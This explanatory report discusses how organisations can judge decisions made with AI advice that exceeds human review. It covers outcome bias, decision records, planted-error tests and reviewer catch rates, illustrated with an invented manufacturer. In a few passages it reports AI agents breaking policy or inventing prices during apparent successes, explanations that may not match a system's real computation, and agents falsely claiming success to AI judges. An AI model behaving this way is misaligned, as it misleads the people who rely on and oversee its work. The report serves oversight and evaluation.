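# Judging the quality of organisational decisions made with AI advice that people cannot fully review

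## What makes a decision good, and when AI advice outgrows review

AI advice is a recommendation from an artificial intelligence system to people who then decide. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review by psychologists at George Mason University and the Illinois Institute of Technology, separates advisory AI, which offers input and leaves the decision to a person, from "performative" AI, which acts with little or no human input. A system that acts unless a human overseer stops it falls between the two. In practice, the difference between advisory and performative AI can be small. A buyer who approves forty AI recommendations in a morning is formally the decision-maker, but the system has effectively made most of the decisions.

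The usual safeguard is direct review, in which a person reads the AI's recommendation and reasoning and judges whether they are right. The reviewer needs time, knowledge and reasoning they can follow. If any of these is missing, the organisation needs another way to judge its decisions.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because the best surveys count firms that use AI, not decisions shaped by AI advice. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a supplement to the same survey, puts the share of firms using AI in a business function at 18%, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

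Surveys of executives produce much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but the Bank of England holds the copyright, and central banks have more interest in measuring productivity than in promoting AI. Around 70% of the firms use AI, but top executives average only 1.5 hours a week with it, and a quarter of them report not using it. Firm size probably explains part of the gap from the Census figure, since most American businesses are very small. Deloitte reports that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions, which seems a more direct measure of AI's role in decision-making. However, Deloitte sells consulting on this subject, and "support their decisions" could cover anything from help with a plant closure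 to a meeting summary.

### An invented company

Tarnbrook, an invented company, makes commercial refrigerators in a single plant. Its AI system makes 2,000 purchasing recommendations a year on which supplier to use for compressors or sheet steel, how much to order, and whether to buy now or wait. Within 90 days, Tarnbrook knows what each order cost, when it arrived and whether the production line ran short. The system has also advised once on whether to build a second plant, and the result of that decision will take about six years to appear.

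Tarnbrook used AI advice both for purchasing and for the plant, but judging the two kinds of decision is almost entirely different. It will have thousands of purchasing results before it has one from the plant, and by then the people who approved the plant may have left.

### Quality and outcome

Decision analysis is the discipline that studies how to choose well under uncertainty. Ronald Howard coined the term in 1964, according to Strategic Decisions Group's *The Clarity Test*, a consultancy's tribute to him, and he rested a decision on three things: what we want, what we can do and what we know. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016), in *Decision Quality*, expand these into six requirements, which look like this for the second plant:

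- An appropriate frame. Is the question whether to build, or how to meet demand over the next decade?
- Creative alternatives, such as leasing a building, adding a night shift, paying another manufacturer or waiting a year.
- Relevant and reliable information about demand, construction costs and interest rates, including how uncertain each figure is.
- Clear values and trade-offs. Tarnbrook's owners have to say how much debt they would accept for how much growth.
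- Sound reasoning, which combines the alternatives, information and values into a choice.
- Commitment to action, meaning a budget and a person who will carry the choice out.

Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) compares the six requirements to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link. The comparison is a teaching device rather than a measured result, and good alternatives can surely make up for some thin information. But it does fit one failure that matters a great deal with AI. The person who types the question usually sets the frame, so a reviewer can check every line of an answer about what to buy and still miss that nobody asked about leasing.

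The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), which draws on the experience of transportation leaders, gives another list of criteria: factual competence, agreement with the organisation's values, practicality and adaptivity. Like the previous list, it does not include a good result. Adaptivity means room to change course when new information arrives, which would favour building the plant in stages.

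Decision quality is how good a choice was given what people could have known when they made it, regardless of how it turned out. This is stricter than judging the choice by what they knew. If they could have learned from one phone call that a supplier was closing, failing to make the call is a fault in the decision.

Good and bad decisions can each have good or bad results, which gives four cases. The labels come from *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto in Amstat News, and the purchases are Tarnbrook's.

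| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | Deserved win: Tarnbrook checks two suppliers, splits its order between them, and both deliver. | Bad beat: Tarnbrook places the same split order, and a port strike delays both shipments. |
| Bad decision | Dumb luck: Tarnbrook buys a year's compressors from a supplier nobody checked, and the market price jumps a week later. | Just deserts: the supplier nobody checked goes bankrupt with Tarnbrook's deposit. |

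Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people are rewarded before anyone notices the flawed process, so they repeat that process. He explains this problem with two lines on a chart. The forecast line uses only the data available at each date, so it lags when the series jumps. The smoothed line also uses later data, so it starts rising before the jump, as though someone had expected it. Judging a past decision by its result amounts to judging the forecast against the smoothed line.

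### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed that people find it hard to judge the quality of a decision separately from its result. In five experiments, undergraduates judged decisions after being told the result and everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the result should have made no difference to their judgments.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would end his chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, successes scored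 0.70 higher. When asked whether results should count, seven of the last eight students said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when the results were good.

A second experiment, with 41 students and a finer scale from −30 to 30, repeated the finding. The case with the better result got the higher rating in 49% of pairs and the lower rating in 16%. In medical cases, students might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students judged a man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. They rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings also depended on how a rejected gamble would have turned out. Choosing the certain $200 was rated 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

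The bias also affected judgments of the person who made the decision. In the fourth experiment, 29 students predicted how competent each physician would be in future, and a successful outcome raised their ratings by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, a small effect. The fifth asked 111 students about letting another student choose for them in a card game. The other student drew first from a "mystery" deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck, and each red card paid both players $20. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let that student decide for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the student who lost had reasoned better, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch, while drawing a red one is a reason to stay.

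The 1988 participants were small groups of students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the bypass case in a preregistered study with 692 online participants. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. The gap is larger than in 1988, but the comparison is loose because each participant now saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer for consistency, and because the study covers a single scenario. Unlike the 1988 students, most of the new participants thought the outcome should count. The 44 who leaned the other way still gave average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

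Neither study tested managers judging AI advice. Both also lacked a group that saw no result, so it is unclear whether success makes a decision look better or failure makes it look worse. Still, it seems safe for Tarnbrook to conclude that whoever re-examines a past purchase should do so without knowing how it turned out, since believing that results are irrelevant apparently does not stop people from being influenced by them.

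### What results can tell

Baron and Hershey accept that results can be evidence of a decision's quality. When the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result makes it somewhat more likely that the process was bad. This is often the situation with AI advice. Results across a series of similar decisions also teach people about probabilities, just as repeated draws reveal the make-up of an unknown deck of cards.

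Suppose Tarnbrook acts on all 2,000 recommendations in a year, and 200 of those decisions are bad. Suppose also that good decisions turn out well 80% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time. Tarnbrook would then have 440 bad results, 360 from good decisions and 80 from bad ones. The other 120 bad decisions would be among the 1,560 that turned out well. A manager who investigated only the bad results would spend most of their time on good decisions and miss more than half of the bad ones.

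Results are a better guide to decision quality when there are many decisions. If the number of bad decisions tripled to 600, bad results would rise from 440 to 520. When orders succeed or fail independently, chance alone moves the yearly total by about 19 either way (one standard deviation), so a rise of 80 would stand out, although nobody could tell which orders were bad decisions. The second plant is a single decision, so there is no total to compare. Under the same assumptions, one failure after six years would raise the probability that the decision was bad from 10% to about 18%.

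### Three ways advice outgrows direct review

The simplest way for AI advice to outgrow review is through volume. If properly checking one Tarnbrook purchase takes three hours, checking 2,000 takes 6,000 hours. Two buyers who can each spare 400 hours a year have 24 minutes per recommendation. They can still check any single recommendation properly, so they could check a random sample and learn something about the rest.

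A grocery chain's finance director has a different problem when an AI system advises her to rebuild the company's currency protection using options contracts. She has a free week to review this one recommendation, and every sentence is readable. But the conclusion depends on an assumption about how much exchange rates will fluctuate, which only a derivatives specialist could challenge. Spending more time on it herself will not help. Hiring a specialist might, if the company can afford one and can tell a good specialist from a bad one.

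Some AI reasoning is too long or too hidden for anyone to follow. Suppose an insurer's AI system reads 40,000 injury claims, runs several thousand simulations and recommends a large increase in reserves, the money set aside for future payments. The chief actuary has the right expertise and a month to review it, and still cannot retrace the work. The system supplies a five-page explanation, but this summary may not match the computation that produced the recommendation. More time and more experts would not help, so the insurer has to test the advice without retracing the reasoning, for instance by running the system on old claims whose final cost the insurer already knows.

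The three can occur together. Tarnbrook's plant advice is a single item, so volume is no obstacle, but most of the board cannot understand the demand model, and the supporting analysis is longer than any director will read. A signature proves only that someone signed, whatever the law requires of the signatory. How many faults a reviewer with enough time would catch has to be measured.

### Ground truth, baselines and unsound recommendations

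Ground truth is the correct answer or actual result against which someone can score the advice. If the AI system forecasts that steel will arrive in 30 days and it arrives in 41, Tarnbrook has ground truth for the forecast. It has less for the recommendation of which supplier to use, because it cannot observe when the other supplier would have delivered. For the plant, there will be no actual result for six years, and that result will depend on the economy, the builders and the site's managers as well as the quality of the advice.

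A score also needs a baseline, the simple alternative that the advice must beat, such as past practice or the average rate. Suppose 83% of AI-recommended orders arrive on time and within budget, but reordering from the usual supplier, as Tarnbrook's buyers did before, would have achieved 84%. The choice of baseline can decide whether the advice is judged good, because almost any system looks good compared with careless buyers, while an expensive one may not compared with a one-line reorder rule that costs nothing to run. For the plant, plausible baselines are doing nothing and leasing space.

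When results are missing or misleading, the standard has to come from analysis. A recommendation is unsound if a full expert re-analysis, using only what was known at the time, would reject it. By this standard, the year's supply of compressors from the unchecked supplier was unsound even though it saved money when the price jumped, and the split order was sound even though it was hit by a port strike. A full re-analysis may take days, experts disagree, and an expert can share the system's blind spots. But the standard applies to both of Tarnbrook's decisions, and it can be used to judge the plant decision years before the result is known.

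The question of whether Tarnbrook's AI gives good advice is therefore too vague to answer. The evaluator has to specify what the advice should be better than, for which decisions, and on what evidence. For purchasing, that could mean comparing it with the old reorder rule over 2,000 similar orders, using 90-day results and expert re-analysis of some of the orders. For the plant, it means comparing a single choice with leasing or waiting, using evidence that Tarnbrook can gather before it starts to build.

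## Recording decisions and choosing a test for each kind

Tarnbrook has to prepare its evaluation before it knows how the plant or any order turned out, because people who know a result tend to misremember what they expected. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 study) found that people who learned how an event ended rated that ending as more likely and changed their view of which facts had mattered. They were largely unaware of this effect, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told.

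FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of that experiment, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failed ones. But Tarnbrook mainly needs to know whether people remember their own forecasts accurately, and the evidence on that is more consistent. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, even though they rated outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been.

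Feeling sure of a memory doesn't seem to make it more accurate. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the true outcome a 43% chance when a scenario seemed new to them, and about 25 percentage points more when they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly. None of these studies followed managers for six years, but memory is unlikely to improve over a longer gap.

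Warning people about the problem is probably not enough either. In *Before You Make That Big Decision…*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write that, in their experience, awareness of biases has done little to improve business decisions. According to The Week's *How your organization can improve decision-making*, Kahneman advised buying a cheap notebook and keeping track of decisions in it.

### What a decision record contains

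A decision record is a dated note of the options, forecasts, reasons and unaided human view, which someone writes before anyone knows the outcome. The template in Alliance for Decision Education's *keeping a decision journal* asks for the date, the decision to be made, the relevant variables, the alternatives, the choice and the expected outcomes. AI advice needs a few more fields. This is Tarnbrook's record for the second plant:

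| Field | Entry, 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Question and options | How should we meet demand until 2032? Build a second plant for $40 million, lease a building, add a night shift, pay another manufacturer, or wait a year. |
| Own view before seeing the advice | Operations director: lease. 45% chance that a new plant would run at 80% of capacity or more in 2032. Finance director: wait a year. 35% chance. |
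| AI recommendation | Build now. 70% chance that the plant runs at 80% of capacity or more in 2032. 80% chance that orders grow by at least 6% in the next 12 months. |
| Model version and inputs | Name and version of the system, the exact question typed, five years of orders, the builder's quote and the interest-rate forecast. |
| Key assumptions | Orders grow 6% a year. Borrowing costs stay below 7%. The largest customer renews its contract in 2027. |
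| What would show the decision wrong, and by when | Orders grow by less than 3% by March 2027. The largest customer leaves by December 2027. The plant runs below 60% of capacity in 2032. |
| Final choice and any override | Build in two stages, the second only if orders reach the forecast in 2027. This changes the AI's advice to build everything now, in order to limit debt. |
| What nobody reviewed | The board checked the building costs. Nobody on the board checked the demand model. |

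The directors write down their own view before they open the AI's report, so that Tarnbrook can later tell whether the advice changed their minds. It needs to know this to measure how far they rely on the advice. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose the same order for accountants, but have not tested whether their protocol improves judgment. They warn that a mistaken first estimate can itself become an anchor. Tarnbrook can reduce this risk by keeping both the first view and the revised one, so that changing one's mind is a normal part of the record.

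The directors and the AI forecast the same event, so Tarnbrook can compare their probabilities. The AI's 12-month forecast of orders is also useful because Tarnbrook can check it in a year, whether or not it builds.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues that an explanation should record reasoning as it occurred, not summarise it afterwards. The directors can record their reasoning this way, but the AI may not be able to. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that a model's reasons exist, if anywhere, in internal activity that people cannot currently interpret. Tarnbrook should therefore keep the AI's written reasons as claims to check, and keep the model version and inputs so that someone can ask the same question again. If the supplier withdraws that model, Tarnbrook should add a dated note that nobody can repeat the analysis.

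Each sign that the decision was wrong needs a number and a date. Choosing the date takes thought because results can change. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) treats a success or failure as final only when no remaining event within the scope of the test can change it. After 90 days, Tarnbrook has a final result for a compressor order's price and delivery, but the compressors could still break down in their second year. If the largest customer leaves in 2027, the board has a reason to reopen the plant decision, but not proof that it decided badly in 2026.

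*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) suggests that a record should state what a decision does not establish, and the last row of the table follows this suggestion. People tend to read "accepted" as "true". For example, a future manager might take "approved by the board" to mean that somebody checked the demand model.

Brandes also argues that the record has to exist when the decision is made, because a reader cannot tell a record written later from a rationalisation. American courts similarly judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Tarnbrook could adopt the same rule by letting people add dated notes to a record but never rewrite it.

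### Sorting decisions by the evidence they will produce

Which test suits a decision depends on how soon its result arrives, how often similar decisions come up and how easily the company can undo it. Fast results let Tarnbrook learn while the same AI model is still in use. Repetition lets it separate skill from luck. Reversibility affects when the testing has to happen: Tarnbrook can try a new steel supplier for a month and switch back, but it has to test the case for a plant before the builders pour concrete. (Sorting decisions by risk, to settle how much authority the AI should have, is a separate exercise.)

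| Kind of decision | Tarnbrook example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, with quick and clear results | Forecasting when steel will arrive | Scoring against outcomes: compare the AI's probabilities with what happened. |
| Frequent, quick and easy to reverse | Choosing a supplier for a routine order | Controlled comparison: choose at random which orders follow the AI and which follow the old reorder rule. |
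| Rare, slow and hard to reverse | Building the second plant | Consistency checks, which test whether the AI's answers can all be true together, and local checks, which test one small part of a claim. |
| Frequent, but with slow, missing or misleading results | Choosing compressors that must last ten years | Random audit: experts fully re-analyse decisions drawn at random. |

Purchasing decisions need more than one of these tests. Scoring works for the AI's delivery forecasts but not for its choice of supplier, because the organisation sees results only for the supplier it used (selective outcomes). A controlled comparison can show whether the AI's choices work better on average, and an audit can identify what was wrong with individual choices.

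A company can sometimes change a decision so that a better test becomes available. If Tarnbrook builds the plant in two stages, it can reverse half of the decision until 2027, when it will have a year of orders to compare with the forecast.

Many decisions also have to be split into parts before anyone can sort them. Huang and colleagues separate work that someone can check by tracing or recalculating from work that requires a choice between defensible assumptions. For the plant, the loan payments are the first kind and the 6% growth rate is the second. When two people sorted 20 invented accounting cases this way, both placed only 12 clearly in one category or the other. Tarnbrook should therefore expect some disagreement about which test applies, and can use two tests where the stakes justify it.

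### Judging each decision within a process

The plant decision contains smaller decisions, such as what question to ask, how to forecast demand and which options to cost. Reviewers can judge each of these steps by the information available at the time (decision-level assessment) or judge only the final result (outcome-level assessment).

*A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) applies decision-level assessment to automated machine learning (AutoML), software that builds a prediction model by preparing data, choosing which features of the data to use and selecting a type of model. In recent systems, AI agents make these choices. Du and colleagues reviewed 23 such systems and found that all the developers reported final performance, but none reported a systematic measure of whether each choice was sound.

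A bad choice can leave the final score unchanged or even raise it. For example, if an agent rescales all its data before setting some aside for the final test, information from the test data leaks into training and may raise the score.

Du and colleagues propose an "evaluation agent" that reads the logs of a finished run and scores each decision for appropriateness, consistency, completeness, efficiency and risk. In their first experiment, they planted faults in 75 of 125 decisions across five datasets. The agent flagged 68 of the 75 faulty decisions and 5 of the 50 sound ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.919 out of 1.

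In most companies, a larger share of the evaluation agent's flags would be false alarms, because faulty decisions would be less common than in the experiment, where they made up 60% of the total. If 200 of Tarnbrook's 2,000 purchasing decisions were bad and the agent flagged good and bad decisions at the same rates as in the experiment, it would flag about 181 bad decisions and 180 good ones. About half of its flags would be false alarms, compared with 7% in the experiment.

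The second experiment used 60 short pieces of reasoning, 48 of them flawed. The evaluation agent got 75% right, while a simple rule-based detector got 28% and a language model without the same structure got 27%. The evaluation agent did worst when an agent's stated reasoning did not match its action, getting 6 of 12 right. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because calling every piece flawed would be right 80% of the time about whether a piece was sound or flawed.

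In the third experiment, Du and colleagues examined finished models instead of decisions. This approach still assesses outcomes, but more of them. One model explained 86% of the variation in California house prices, but its error rose by 391% when 30% of the data was missing.

The fourth experiment comes closest to showing what a company would like to know, which is what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Du and colleagues evaluated 45 alternative choices and estimated that their effects on final performance ranged from −4.9% to +8.3%, with the choice of model mattering most. Tarnbrook could do something similar with a demand forecast by changing the growth assumption and rerunning it, but it cannot rerun six years to see how a leased building would have worked out.

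This work is a proof of concept. Although the framework describes language models as judges, Du and colleagues tested a version that used fixed rules with added random noise, and the fourth experiment used simulated performance. The reported F1 score for the first experiment was 0.919, but the average over 500 repetitions was 0.895, and only 14.4% of repetitions matched or beat the reported score. The experiments show how to set up decision-level assessment, but provide little evidence of how well an AI judge would do it in practice.

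There is better evidence that judging only outcomes misses a lot. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three language models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Between 27% and 78% of each model's apparent successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or inventing a price. Counting only clean successes, those without violations, also changed the ranking. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%) but a lower clean success rate (16% against 27%). GPT-5 judged the violations, including its own, but people who checked a random sample of 150 judgments agreed with 89% of them. The method treats minor and serious violations alike, and its policy checks need written rules, so Tarnbrook would first have to write down what a proper purchase involves, such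 as checking a new supplier's accounts.

The wording of the reviewer's question also affects the assessment. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports that AI judges assessing the steps of a long task give every step a similar score when asked about the eventual outcome, but give more varied scores when asked what each step contributed. Tarnbrook should ask whether 6% growth was a reasonable assumption in March 2026, rather than whether the plant will succeed.

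Reviewers can only do this if the record shows each step separately. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a medical AI system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability of each option, so that doctors can go through a missed diagnosis step by step. Its evaluation used past cases, so it is not yet clear how doctors would use those records. For repeated work such as purchasing, Tarnbrook could also choose at random which steps to review and see whether the final results improve. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on AI agents in *Knowing When to Intervene*.

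### The costs of recording

The first drawback of keeping records is the time it takes. A few days spent on the record for a $40 million plant hardly matter, but 15 minutes for each of 2,000 purchases would take 500 of the 800 hours that Tarnbrook's two buyers have for reviewing. Software can automatically log the advice, the model version, the inputs and whether the buyer accepted, revised or overrode the advice, as in the audit log that *TRUST-ESD* (2026) proposes for business decisions. The buyers could then spend 25 hours writing full records for a random 100 purchases, including the view they held before seeing the advice.

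Records also create a legal risk. In a lawsuit, the other side can often demand a company's internal documents, and if the plant fails, a lender's lawyer could use the finance director's 35% against Tarnbrook. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, and 11% said that outside organisations had queried or challenged their records. Tarnbrook's lawyers should decide in advance what to keep and for how long, and apply the same rule whether decisions turn out well or badly. Records should contain forecasts and reasons, not speculation about blame, and nobody should delete them once a lawsuit looks likely. Keeping no record isn't obviously safer, because the company would then have to defend itself with old emails and people's memories.

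Fear of exposure may also stop junior staff from disagreeing in writing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI developers show a supervisor, but not the public, the names of people who challenged a decision. Tarnbrook could restrict access similarly, although a court might still order it to hand over the names.

The hardest problem to control is that people write records to look good. In the same survey, 58 people said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was positive. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded it, and one described colleagues altering data in bulk to meet their targets, then changing it back after the audit. Almost half said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, which gives people a motive to make their records look good. Tarnbrook should keep decision records out of staff appraisals.

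Checking that every field is present doesn't solve this. Brandes made 164 defective copies of three invented records, and a program that checked their structure rejected all 51 with a missing section but none of the other 113. He also examined 25 real statements from online platforms about why they had restricted content or accounts, and 18 had no free text saying why the item broke the rule.

A false record can pass every automatic check, so Tarnbrook needs evidence that the writer does not control. It can lock each record at the time of the decision, then compare a random sample with emails and system logs. A person should make the comparison, at least for now. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that AI judges tend to believe an agent that confidently claims success, whether or not it succeeded, and they may accept a well-written decision record just as easily.

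## Measuring what human reviewers catch

A decision record can show that a buyer reviewed an order, but not whether the buyer would have noticed a mistake in it. Asking buyers whether they check doesn't settle this either. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, but someone can check often and still miss most of the errors.

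Tarnbrook needs to know its reviewers' catch rate, the share of errors that they flag. It can't calculate this from real errors alone, because it doesn't know how many the reviewers missed. But it can add known mistakes, called planted errors, to the recommendations and count how many the reviewers find.

### Running a planted-error test

Suppose Tarnbrook plants 50 errors over a year, about one a week, alongside its 2,000 real recommendations. The quality manager, who has no part in purchasing, runs the test.

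She starts from past purchases that went wrong for reasons someone could have spotted at the time, because the AI may never make the errors she invents. She takes a real recommendation, changes it so that it favours the wrong supplier or quantity, and adjusts the rest to match. If she changed a price without updating the total, she would mostly be testing the buyers' arithmetic. An outside expert then re-analyses each altered recommendation, since a planted error only counts if it makes the recommendation unsound. This check can rule out quite a few planted errors. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted 34 errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and later discarded 8 as invalid.

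Some of the planted errors should be omissions, because a buyer is less likely to notice a missing fact than a wrong price that is on the page. To plant an omission, the quality manager deletes the lines about a supplier's late deliveries and changes the recommendation to favour that supplier.

The buyers know that Tarnbrook runs such tests, but not when, how often or on which orders. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, which would raise the catch rate a little. Secret testing would avoid that, but the buyers would probably find out, and then they might stop cooperating. The planted recommendations arrive through the usual software in the usual format. The quality manager keeps a list of them and cancels any planted order before it reaches a supplier.

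A buyer catches an error only by flagging it for the right reason. If the planted error is a wrong price and the buyer objects to the delivery date, the buyer has missed the error. The quality manager also has to count false alarms, which are flags on sound recommendations, because a buyer who flagged every recommendation would flag all 50 errors without telling them apart from the sound recommendations.

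Finally, she checks what happened to each flagged order. Suppose the buyers flag 22 of the 50 planted errors but approve 6 of those orders anyway, because the production line is short of steel or the AI's answer to a question reassures them. The catch rate would be 44%, but the review would have stopped only 16 errors, or 32%.

Here are the 22 catches by type of error:

| Type | Example | Planted | Caught |
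|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The recommendation gives last year's price for sheet steel. | 15 | 10 |
| Faulty reasoning | It orders six months of compressors for a discount that is smaller than the cost of storing them. | 15 | 7 |
| Omission | It leaves out the supplier's three late deliveries this spring. | 20 | 5 |

### From a catch rate to the number of missed errors

With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval around the 44% catch rate runs from about 31% to 58%, so Tarnbrook can't tell whether its buyers catch a third of errors or more than half. Planting 200 errors would narrow the interval to about 37% to 51%, but then one recommendation in eleven would be fake.

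In the same year, the buyers also flag 223 of the 2,000 real recommendations. Experts re-analyse all 223 and confirm that 30 are unsound. Tarnbrook can now estimate what it couldn't observe:

- If the 30 confirmed errors are 44% of all the real errors, there were about 68 (30 ÷ 0.44).
- The buyers therefore missed about 38.
- The other 1,932 recommendations were sound, and the buyers flagged 193 of them, a false-alarm rate of 10%.
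- Only 30 of the 223 flags, about 13%, were right.

Replacing 44% with the ends of the interval gives a range of 22 to 66 missed errors. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the count of 30 confirmed errors is also subject to chance.

False alarms take a lot of time to follow up. Re-analysing 223 flagged recommendations at three hours each takes 669 hours, nearly as long as the 800 hours the two buyers spend on the whole review. Halving the false-alarm rate would save about 290 of those hours. Experts could probably dismiss many false alarms in less than three hours, but Tarnbrook should set aside time for this follow-up before it asks its buyers to flag more.

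All of this assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the buyers actually catch only 25% of real errors, then 30 confirmed errors imply 120 in total and 90 missed. The assumption can fail just because real errors are a different mix of types from the planted ones. The buyers caught 67% of the planted wrong facts but only 25% of the omissions, so it is better to estimate each type separately. Suppose the 30 real errors they found were 12 wrong facts, 8 cases of faulty reasoning and 10 omissions. That implies about 18, 17 and 40 real errors of each type, or 75 altogether, and 30 of the 45 missed errors would be omissions. These estimates are rough, since a catch rate of 5 out of 20 has a confidence interval of about 11% to 47%.

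In most tests, planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones. Someone has to be able to confirm that each one is an error, which excludes mistakes that experts would argue about or that nobody has thought of. Tests also tend to contain more errors than normal work does. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, cites research showing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Tarnbrook therefore has reason to spread its planted errors over the year instead of putting them into one week. It still needs a random audit to find out directly how many errors got through.

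### Experts and business users

The catch rate and false-alarm rate in the Tarnbrook example come from a study by Dong and colleagues. Their AI system, EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its rationale, rated how much they agreed with it, and could revise their own score.

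The researchers had planted errors by moving some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors. Across the 26 valid planted errors, the experts disagreed with the AI 44% of the time, compared with 10% for scores that were about right. They caught larger errors more often, with a catch rate of 29% when the planted score was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. They caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

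The 44% figure may be optimistic for Tarnbrook. The researchers left out errors that a person could only recognise with knowledge from outside the video, and one real error suggests that these are easy to miss. A video about cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. EduPanel flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge. Planted errors also made up more than a fifth of the scores, whereas only about 3% of recommendations are unsound in the Tarnbrook example. On the other hand, the "right" scores came from a single researcher who had read the AI's comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other, so some apparent misses may be differences of opinion.

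After seeing the AI's scores, the experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that people can recognise a faulty output without acting on it. In this experiment, though, doing nothing was usually safe, because each expert had already given a score and leaving it unchanged kept the planted error out. Of the 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, only about 11 (17% of those revised) moved toward the false score and away from the right one.

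Tarnbrook's purchasing software has the opposite default, and the AI's order goes through if the buyer does nothing. With the same reluctance to change things, buyers would let bad purchases through even after detecting the errors. Tarnbrook could reverse the default by having every flag hold the order until someone resolves it.

Unlike the experts in that study, the people Virk and Liu (2025) studied in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* had to judge technical work outside their own field, as Tarnbrook's board must. The researchers asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in eight AI analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an invented television company. The AI had made the faults itself, so the study did not rely on planted errors being realistic.

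A highlighted note on each task warned the ten participants that the AI often makes mistakes. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in basic pay, and everyone had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. Even so, the participants did not reliably catch any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that were serious enough to cause a bad decision. For example, when the AI was asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, it tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed.

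Participants found omissions especially hard to catch. Most participants missed that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. Nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to its sales forecast. Some criticisms were also wrong. For example, a real estate manager objected that the AI should have used more data for testing its model than for building it.

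Virk and Liu then recruited 18 new participants and tried to make the analyses easier to judge. Breaking the text into numbered steps helped with the obvious pricing flaw, which 8 of 9 people now caught. When the researchers also listed two alternatives to each step, only 4 of 9 caught it, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to show which format is better, and the AI model, Llama 3.1, is now old. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to see.

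Tarnbrook can also use planted errors to test the review of its plant decision, even though it makes that decision only once. Before the board meets, the quality manager gives the reviewers a copy of the supporting analysis with eight errors planted in the building costs and eight in the demand model. If they find six of the errors in the building costs but only one in the demand model, the board knows that the demand model hasn't been properly checked and can hire someone to check it. After the test, the quality manager has to tell everyone where the errors were and make sure that the board receives the clean version. The same test could be used on an AI checker.

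### Review capacity

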